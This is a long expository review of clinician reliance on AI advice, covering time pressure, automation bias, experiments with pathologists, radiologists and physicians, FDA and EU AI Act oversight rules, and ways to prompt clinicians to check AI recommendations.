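### Four kinds of time pressure

A deadline limits the time for a single decision. If a patient is in septic shock, a doctor who spends 20 minutes checking the AI's advice may do more harm by waiting than she prevents by finding an error.

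When patients are queuing, no decision has a fixed time limit, but every extra minute with one patient delays the next. An AI that prompts clinicians to think again can lengthen the queue. In the Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If patients arrived every 15 minutes and every visit took the median time, a clinician without the tool would keep up. A clinician using it would fall another 1.4 minutes behind with each patient and be 28 minutes late after 20 patients.

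Interruptions break up a clinician's attention, even when she has enough time overall. A nurse who stops halfway through checking a dose to answer a call has to start again, or may come back believing she had finished.

Slow software can make doctors rely on AI less or more, depending on which part is slow. If the AI's reply arrives after the doctor has explained her plan to the patient, as happened in Kenya, the easiest thing to do is ignore it. But when the advice appears at once and the patient's old test results take a minute to load, accepting the advice without looking at the results is easiest.

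Clinicians in a hurry tend to choose whichever response takes the least effort. That usually means closing a pop-up, but signing an order that the AI has already filled in. Time pressure therefore doesn't always lead to over-reliance.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

Suppose a clinician can either follow a piece of advice immediately or check it first. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × d × L > c

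where p is the chance that the advice is right, d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L is the harm an undetected error would do, and c is the cost of the time the check takes. The left side is the harm that a check prevents on average.

Dr Evans, an invented doctor, uses an AI that recommends drug doses and is right 95% of the time. She would give up 100 minutes of her time to prevent one wrong dose, so L is 100 minutes. A full check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors. On average, it prevents harm equivalent to 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes of her time, which is more than the three minutes it takes, so it is worth doing.

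In an emergency, the clinician has only one minute to check the dose. She can see whether it looks normal but can't look up the patient's kidney function, so she finds only 15% of errors. On average, the check prevents 0.05 × 0.15 × 100 = 0.75 minutes' worth of harm but takes one minute, so she does better to accept the dose unchecked.

| | Time spent | Average harm from errors she misses | Total cost per patient |
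|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Hurried check | 1 minute | 4.25 minutes | 5.25 minutes |
| No check | 0 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Dr Evans made the best choice available in the emergency, but the share of patients who get a wrong dose has risen from one in 100 to one in 20. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's errors can lose that protection even when every doctor behaves sensibly.

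The other kinds of time pressure also fit the formula. A queue raises c. If Dr Evans counts each minute double because other patients are waiting, the full check counts as six minutes and is no longer worth doing. Interruptions lower d without shortening the check. If they cause her to miss half of the errors, a three-minute check prevents only 2.5 minutes' worth of harm.

If a wrong dose of a particular drug is ten times as harmful, even the hurried check is worth doing, because it takes one minute and prevents 7.5 minutes' worth of harm. Doctors in a hurry should therefore drop checks on low-risk drugs first.

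The formula uses the AI's average accuracy, 95%, but Dr Evans needs the chance that the AI is right about this patient. If the dose looks odd to her and she puts that chance at 80%, the hurried check is worth three minutes. The formula also leaves out the harm a check can do, because a doctor in a hurry may "correct" advice that was right. If this happened in 1% of the cases where the AI was right, and did as much harm as a wrong dose from the AI, the average loss would be 0.95 minutes per patient, more than the hurried check saves.

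When an alert is usually false, the quickest response is to dismiss it, so p becomes the chance that dismissing it is right. In the earlier invented sepsis example, 14% of alerts were true, so p would be 86%. A nurse with no time to examine the patient might dismiss the alert, and haste would lead to under-reliance. But missing sepsis is so harmful that even a poor check would usually be worthwhile.

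### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test the effects of time pressure. They recruited 28 people who work in pathology: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician. Just over half had more than 15 years' experience.

The task was to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If a pathologist overestimates it, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and wrongly report that a mutation is absent. Counting every cell is more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists normally make a quick visual estimate.

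Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, ten of the images came with a 10-second countdown, after which the screen restricted what participants could do. The estimates came from a working model, and its errors were left in. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

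An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, 25% being the level that one common sequencing method needs. In a negative consultation, the participant estimated correctly without the AI, saw an incorrect AI estimate and then gave an incorrect final estimate. The researchers also measured how many percentage points each estimate was from the true figure.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
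|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Reliance, measured as the normalised weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent, because hurried participants relied more on the AI and so were further from the truth when it was wrong.

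The AI still helped people under time pressure. It significantly reduced errors overall, and participants who had both the AI and a countdown had a lower average error (12.2 points) than participants who had neither (13.6).

### Doubts about the pathology result

The claim about severity is based on 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely within each group. If we treat the cases as independent, the published standard deviations give the 8.4-point difference a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +21, so the countdown may have had no effect on severity. The researchers did not test the difference for significance and presented the figures as descriptive only.

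The finding that negative consultations were equally frequent is also imprecise. With 280 decisions in each condition, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction, which is large relative to a rate of 7%.

The experiment also doesn't establish that AI helps more when people are hurried. The AI cut the average error by 3.1 points with the countdown and 1.8 points without it, but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant (interaction p = 0.46).

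A more basic problem is that nobody judged the images twice without the AI. People often give a different answer when they see the same image two weeks later, and the measure of reliance counts any change as movement towards the AI. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% and then ignores the AI's estimate of 60%. If her second estimate is 35%, her reliance score is 0.17. If the countdown makes her more erratic and her second estimate is 25%, the score is 0.30. Her reliance appears to have risen, although she ignored the AI in both cases. The countdown probably did make estimates more erratic, since participants made larger errors under it even when they worked without the AI.

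The researchers also used a regression, which accounts for the direction of the change, to predict each final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the participant's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This is better evidence of reliance, but it isn't conclusive. A pathologist who ignored the AI and judged the image afresh would still often come close to a good AI estimate, because both were estimating the same true figure. And if haste made her first estimate less accurate, it would predict her second less well, so the regression could shift weight to the AI's estimate. A control group that did both rounds without AI would show how much of the change has nothing to do with the AI. It would also show how many negative consultations occurred because an estimate crossed the 25% line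 by chance, since a change from 24% to 26% can be enough.

Even a real increase in reliance could be good if participants mainly followed the AI when it was right. In a further analysis, the weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests participants could tell good advice from bad, although some of the gap would appear even if they estimated again without advice, because people who do badly on an image the first time tend to do better the second. The paper doesn't report these weights separately for hurried and unhurried estimates, so it is unclear whether haste made participants worse at judging the advice.

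The countdown was also artificial, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. In a pathology laboratory, time pressure comes from the number of specimens, and a pathologist with a long queue can decide how to divide her time, perhaps spending five seconds on a sample obviously full of tumour and two minutes on one close to 25%. A fixed countdown removes that choice, so it may exaggerate the damage a queue would do. But a ten-image block doesn't reproduce the tiredness of a full day's work.

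### Experiments outside medicine

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had tested time pressure long before this experiment, with conflicting results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people used an automated aid to find targets in a simulated drone task. Hurried participants depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

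The researchers saw time pressure as a possible cure for under-reliance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), a follow-up study, reports that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a very good aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people in a hurry went along with the aid and matched or beat it. The follow-up also found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people lose little by relying on their own eyes in that case.

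Time pressure did not improve performance in either of the two simulated luggage-screening experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020). Participants had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and worked alone, with a highly reliable system or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the system gave its advice before participants inspected the X-ray, and time pressure reduced performance with or without the system. In the second, the system gave its advice afterwards, and time pressure reduced performance only for people working alone. In both experiments, people with a system mostly did worse than the system by itself.

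Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance, but the work's main conclusions are about performance. A hurried person can do worse by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice, so we can't tell which happened from a fall in performance alone.

Rieger and Manzey later measured checking more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, and the researchers tracked mouse movements to measure how much of the image they searched. People searched less under time pressure, and also when they had help from a highly reliable system. Time pressure made people worse at detecting targets when they worked without the system, but not when they had it.

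These participants seem to have checked less because they trusted the system, which is the right response according to the formula for Dr Evans. But they performed worse than the system alone, with or without time pressure, so their remaining checks must have led them to overrule it in ways that did more harm than good.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people choose uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. People were less accurate when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. A display that revealed more about the advice improved their accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. A hospital could therefore expect such a display to help its staff, but not to protect them from the effects of a busy day.

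### Lay people and sick aliens

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied over-reliance itself, although with lay people recruited online. In each puzzle, participants used logical rules to prescribe medicine to an imaginary alien. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Participants under time pressure saw a timer for the whole session and another that suggested a 60-second limit per puzzle.

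In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them. Among those who saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle, over-reliance rose from 41% without timers to 59% with them. Over-reliance here meant giving the same answer as the AI when it had not recommended the best medicine. That measure includes people who would have made the same choice alone, so the rise is more informative than either figure.

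Timers barely reduced accuracy for people with the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for an acceptable medicine, they scored 0.77 without timers and 0.74 with them, while their average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. The score of people without the AI fell much more, from 0.66 to 0.51. Relying on the AI was therefore a reasonable response to the timers, even though it led people to accept more bad advice. The same behaviour could be a mistake with an AI that erred more often, or in a task where one bad error outweighs many small gains.

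An earlier experiment by the same team gave a weaker result. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and over-reliance rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked against a timer kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, which made the two kinds of block more alike. If clinicians do the same, those who get used to accepting advice unchecked on busy shifts could keep doing so on quiet ones.

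The people who over-relied most in the first half of a session also tended to over-rely most in the second half, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires didn't reliably predict who they would be.

Time pressure can also reduce reliance. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which participants answered a question, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Giving them less time before their first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. This fits the idea that people in a hurry tend to choose the easiest response, which is to keep their own answer if they have already given one and to take the AI's if they have not.

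The order of events may therefore explain part of the conflict between these studies, as may the difficulty of the task and the quality of the aid. The experiments outside medicine did not involve clinicians deciding about real patients, and their time limits ranged from 4.5 seconds to a minute. They are better evidence that time pressure can change reliance than of how often it does so on a ward.

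### Workload in real clinics

Hospitals have more relevant data than any laboratory, because their software records when each alert appeared, how the clinician responded and how many patients the unit had at the time. Yet there is little field evidence on workload and reliance, and seemingly none on how reliance changes over a long shift.

The studies of TREWS and of sepsis alerts in English hospitals come closest to showing what time pressure does to reliance. They suggest that busy clinicians respond to alerts later, but they don't show whether busy clinicians become worse at telling true alerts from false ones.

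Comparing how often clinicians accept alerts on busy and quiet days could mislead, because the patients differ too. The invented sepsis model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On a quiet day, when 2% of patients have sepsis, 14% of its alerts are true. On a busy winter day, when 4% have it, 25% are true. A nurse whose judgement stayed the same would accept a larger share of alerts on the busy day, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that workload had made her rely on the AI more.

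To avoid this error, researchers would have to analyse true and false alerts separately and compare each clinician with herself at different times. If she accepted more of both kinds when the ward was full, she would probably be checking less and following the AI by default, and would need protection against wrong advice. If she accepted fewer of both, she would probably be dismissing alerts by default, and would need fewer or better alerts.

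Changes of mind would be harder to measure, because researchers would need to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. Asking takes time, so on a busy shift it would add to the pressure the researchers were trying to study.

### Urgent decisions in US guidance

American regulators already treat shortage of time as a reason for closer oversight. The legal exemption for clinical decision-support software has four criteria. The third is that the software supports or makes recommendations to a clinician, which the FDA contrasts with replacing or directing the clinician's judgement. The fourth is that clinicians can check the recommendations for themselves.

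Software for time-critical decisions failed both criteria under the FDA's 2022 guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces. The FDA argued that such software in effect directs clinicians to act, and that they have no time to review its advice.

The FDA replaced this version on 6 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The new version removed most of the statements that time-critical software fails the third criterion, but National Law Review reported that at least one remained, perhaps by oversight. The FDA deleted the leftover wording later that month and called the change a minor correction.

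Software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth criterion, and failing any one criterion makes it a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's records to detect sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm.

The 2026 version made the urgency of a decision matter more in one respect by relaxing another rule. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options used to fail the third criterion. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Several of the FDA's examples pair a product that qualifies for this leniency with one that doesn't and is used for more urgent decisions.

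| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA continues to regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

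The guidance also states as fact that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Its only cited source for this is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. Results from later experiments are less consistent. Over-reliance rose clearly in one of Swaroop's two experiments, but negative consultations among the pathologists in Rosbach's study were equally common with and without the countdown.

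The FDA's policy doesn't depend on whether time pressure makes doctors more biased, because a doctor who has no time to review a recommendation can't meet the condition that justifies the exemption.

A larger gap is that the FDA considers how urgent the decision is, but not how busy the clinician is. Its examples of software that can qualify as exempt include warnings about drug interactions and allergies, which doctors often see in the middle of other work and mostly override. In its examples of products that meet the fourth criterion, the FDA assumes that the clinician will have enough time and training to understand the evidence behind the recommendation. That may be true of a specialist planning treatment for kidney failure, but less so of a clinician seeing six patients an hour. The FDA doesn't specifically ask developers to test this assumption, but they could do so by comparing how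 long clinicians take to review a recommendation with the time they have on a normal shift.

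## Getting clinicians to check: order of advice, warning signals and training

A hospital can rarely give its clinicians more time to review AI advice, but it can change how they use the time they have. It might ask for their own judgement before showing the advice, mark advice that looks doubtful, hide advice that is unlikely to help, or train clinicians to expect errors. All these methods aim to reduce over-reliance, but some also lead clinicians to ignore more good advice, so a trial has to measure both over-reliance and how often clinicians reject good advice.

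### Training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half.

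Both groups saw the same advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, scores on the cases with flawed advice must have averaged about 62%, 23 points lower than with sound advice.

The researchers concluded that the errors caused automation bias even in trained physicians. But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the 23-point difference combines the harm from the wrong advice with the help that the second group did not get. If these physicians would have scored 75% alone, the missing help would account for 10 of the points and the harm for only 13.

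The trial also can't show whether the course reduced the harm, because every physician had taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign the course at random and then give wrong advice to both groups. The results suggest that a 20-hour course is not enough by itself, though it may still help.

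Training takes no time away from patients during a visit, but a 20-hour course for 1,000 clinicians uses 20,000 working hours, or roughly 11 years of one person's full-time work. Practice may teach more than lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a chatbot in an exercise. The coaching in Kenya went further by showing clinicians figures from their own visits.

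### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a developer must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output and override it.

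This duty does not yet apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives two start dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for standalone AI and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* explains that systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

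The duty may also be narrowed before it takes effect. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, allows the European Commission to limit several requirements, including Article 14, where medical device law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* adds that a proposed revision of device law would make the device rules the main framework for these products.

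Hospitals and developers already have a duty to support "AI literacy". They must take measures to help their staff understand AI, but under the amended law they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Errors misled both the trained physicians in Pakistan and the forewarned students in Skitka's flight simulation, so awareness looks like a weak safeguard. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Giving a doctor six minutes per patient, for example, may cause more over-reliance than leaving a notice out of the manual. However, Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", with suitable interface tools. A regulator could read this as requiring evidence that clinicians catch errors, which would be a much stricter test than awareness.

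### A traffic light beside the advice

The Pakistani team next tested a warning signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see GPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two additions. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors.

One addition was GPT-5.1's accuracy on standard medical tests, which stayed the same for every case. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. The trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains that three LLMs each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and that the average set the colour:

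- Red if the average was below GPT-5.1's usual accuracy.
- Orange if it was above that figure but below 100%.
- Green only if it was 100%.

Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice, so some of the gain could have come from physicians following good advice more readily when the light was green. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, the gain would be about 15 points on each.

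Qazi and colleagues call the additions a "nudge", which suggests that they prompted physicians to think harder. But the light also gave physicians new information, because it was in effect a second opinion on each recommendation. Physicians could have scored better without thinking harder, just by distrusting any recommendation with a red light. The benchmark figure can't have helped in this way, since it was the same for good and bad advice.

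Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving another group lights with random colours. If those physicians also improved, the light would be working as a prompt to check. If they did not, the benefit would come from the ratings, and a hospital might do better to use them earlier, by having software correct or withhold recommendations rated as bad instead of showing them to a doctor with a red light.

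An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that a confidence figure is enough. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, told some lay participants how confident a simulated AI was whenever it was unsure. These participants did not do significantly better than those who saw the same advice and explanation without the figure.

### When the light is wrong

A red light that warns about the AI is also an alert, so the same false-alarm calculation applies to it. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 recommendations.

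| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Red lights on wrong advice | Red lights on right advice | Red lights that are justified | Wrong advice without a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the trial) | 400 | 50 | 89% | 100 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |

At the trial's error rate, physicians would soon learn that a red light meant the advice was probably wrong. But if the AI were wrong 2% of the time, six in seven red lights would be false alarms, and doctors might reject good advice or stop noticing the colour. The advice would still be much safer overall, but we can infer little from the trial about how people would respond to a light that was usually wrong.

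The rule for red makes this worse. If GPT-5.1's usual accuracy were 85% and the three LLMs were 80% confident in a recommendation, the light would be red. But if that confidence were well founded, the recommendation would be right four times out of five, so a physician who read red as "wrong" would usually be mistaken.

The opposite failure is a green light on bad advice, which may make a doctor less careful than no light would. The trial probably made this failure rarer than in practice. GPT-5.1 was one of the three LLMs that set the colour, so it was partly grading its own advice. This matters less when researchers have planted the error, because the model didn't produce it. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it is more likely to rate it highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake. A fair test would use errors that the advising model made itself.

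### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see a suggestion early tend to start from it and adjust too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A common proposal is therefore to make clinicians record their own judgement before the AI's answer appears. The reliance experiments described earlier gave only weak evidence that this reduces over-reliance.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs, checking each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, while eight had to give their own answers before they could see the AI's and revise their own. The AI alone was 94% accurate.

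| | AI's answers from the start | Own answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, AI right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy, AI wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Radiologists were less likely to agree with the AI when they judged the X-rays before seeing its advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. They rejected more bad advice but also some good advice, so their overall accuracy hardly differed. The differences were small, partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays and everyone agreed that they were absent.

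The eight radiologists rarely revised their first answers. They changed only 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them. Each answer was either "present" or "absent", so either the radiologist or the AI was right in every disagreement, and the accuracy figures imply that the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. These radiologists had anchored on their own first answers instead of the AI's. Cabitza and colleagues found similar under-reliance among clinicians who also committed to a diagnosis first.

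They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and rated its advice less useful. The order mattered little for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists look carefully for those anyway.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order of advice with 70 American physicians. A customised GPT-4 diagnosed each written case either before or after the physician did. As another kind of warning signal, it could then list where the two agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis.

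Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

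This result favours showing the advice early, but the AI alone averaged 87% and the researchers planted no errors. When advice is usually better than the physician's own answer, following it more often will raise her score. The trial therefore can't show how much answering first protects physicians against bad advice. Those who answered first weren't fully protected, since their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's output (and rose in 36%).

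Letting the physician go first also affected the LLM. In a sample of 58 cases, the LLM's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received her answers beforehand, despite instructions to ignore them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use, and the physician may take the agreement as confirmation. Developers can easily avoid this by having the LLM answer from the case notes alone and hiding its answer until the physician has finished.

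In the Milan mammography study, radiologists followed wrong AI advice about as often whether or not they graded the mammogram before seeing it, so it is uncertain whether judging first prevents this error. Judging first may matter more for beginners. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians AI suggestions before they decided whether a child had autism. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the AI was right and never when it was wrong, while fully trained clinicians did no worse when it was wrong. But trainees seem to have made at most six decisions with wrong AI suggestions, and the study had no comparison group that judged first.

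Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice sometimes adds a modest amount of time. Fogliato's radiologists took about as long in either order. Everett's physicians took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. Over 20 patients, these delays would add 19 to 31 minutes to the day.

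Recording clinicians' first judgement before they see the AI's advice takes time, but it also lets hospitals measure how often clinicians correctly follow the advice and how often they correctly reject it. Hospitals can't measure this from an ordinary log of overrides. A hospital could record first judgements in a small random share of cases to learn how its clinicians respond to the AI without slowing every visit.

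### Forced effort

Asking for a first judgement is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Clinicians used such steps long before AI, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which they stop to ask what else could explain the symptoms.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but it was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds for it.

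When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing designs. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient, and its middle row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
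| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. But total accuracy barely changed, so people must have made slightly less use of the AI when it was right. As with the radiologists, some over-reliance had turned into under-reliance. This would still be worthwhile in medicine if following bad advice did more harm than missing good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one a hospital should choose.

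Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the more effective designs less. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but they were only slightly less willing to use them (3.62 compared with 3.78 on a five-point scale), and that difference could be due to chance. Clearer evidence comes from a correlation across designs, in which the people who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. Forcing also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to those who don't, so the clinicians who most need it may benefit least.

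Newer work has not solved this problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes balancing useful friction against disruption as a central challenge. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), requiring people to write their own response before seeing the AI's did not protect them from its errors. They found the step tiring and relied on the AI more without it.

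That study recommends using forcing only when the AI isn't highly confident. This would save time, but it would also alternate forced and unforced cases, which seemed to make people rely on the AI. A doctor who has just worked through three forced cases may accept the AI's advice on the fourth without checking it. Unless the AI's confidence is reliable, this could let dangerous errors through.

Studies have tested some forms of forced effort with clinicians. In Fogliato's and Everett's studies, the participants who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice used one of Buçinca's designs. Chanda's physicians had to rate every citation, but the study had no comparison group that skipped this step.

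Forcing also doesn't account for the trade-off Dr Evans faced in the previous section. She should check a recommendation only when the harm she expects to prevent outweighs the time the check takes. A 30-second delay on every recommendation takes as much time for a harmless cream as for chemotherapy. At 40 recommendations a day, the delays add up to 20 minutes, and a busy doctor may spend them on other work instead of thinking about the patient.

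### Showing advice only in selected cases

Hiding the advice in some cases costs the clinician no time and may save some. The difficulty is choosing the cases. Showing advice improves accuracy when

f × a > (1 − r) × b

where a is the share of cases in which the clinician alone would be wrong and the AI is right, b is the share in which she would be right and the AI is wrong, f is her rate of correct following and r is her rate of correct rejection. The left side counts the errors that the advice corrects, and the right side counts the good judgements that it spoils.

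For example, a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. She follows correct advice in 40% of the cases where it would help her (f) and rejects wrong advice in 70% of the cases where it would hurt her (r). The AI is right 90% of the time on common conditions and 70% on rare ones, and its errors are unrelated to hers.

| Per 100 cases | Common conditions | Rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 18 | 14 |
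| Doctor right, AI wrong | 8 | 24 |
| Errors corrected | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Good judgements spoiled | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Net effect of showing the advice | +4.8 | −1.6 |

The hospital should show her the advice on common conditions and hide it on rare ones. A doctor who was better at judging advice, with f at 60% and r at 90%, would gain six correct decisions per 100 even on the rare conditions, so hiding the advice would harm her patients. If a doctor can't tell good advice from bad at all, the formula reduces to showing the advice only where the AI is more accurate than she is.

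Applying this rule requires knowing how accurate both the AI and the doctor are on each type of case, and few hospitals know this about their doctors. The rule would also remove advice on difficult cases, where doctors are most likely to want it. And a doctor used to seeing advice may take its absence as a sign that nothing is wrong, as she might when COMPOSER abstains.

The simplest alternative is to let the clinician decide when to look, as in Buçinca's button design and both Pakistani trials. But a clinician who is wrong and confident won't ask for advice, which was the weakness of the button in the Kenyan clinics. Software can instead interrupt only when its advice differs from what the clinician has written. This loses little, because advice that matches the clinician's decision seldom changes it. The automatic version of AI Consult works roughly this way, showing a green tick when it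 finds no problem.

Developers could also train the AI to be most useful where clinicians are weakest. Everett and colleagues describe work by Wilder and colleagues (2020), who identified where pathologists made mistakes in detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes, then trained a model to concentrate on those cases. Such a model might score lower on an ordinary accuracy test but improve the results pathologists and the AI achieve together.

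### Evidence from hurried work and live care

None of the clinician trials described in this section varied the time available. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the clinicians in Everett's trial spent 10 to 12 minutes on each. That is nearly as long as a whole visit in the Kenyan clinics, where the clinician also has to question and examine the patient. A signal that takes two seconds to read might keep most of its value when the doctor is in a hurry, but if a red light makes her doubt the AI's answer, she still needs time to find the right one.

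The experiment by Cao and colleagues, from outside medicine, suggests that hurried people who have already answered tend to keep their answer. If a hospital asks hurried doctors to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, they might therefore type one, glance at the AI's and move on. That would protect patients from the AI's errors but waste much of its good advice.

Several of these methods have been tested in live care, but not separately. In Kenya, Penda used coloured signals, coaching and, in the earlier version, advice on request. The randomised trial there compared the whole automatic system with no system, so it can't show what the colours contributed.

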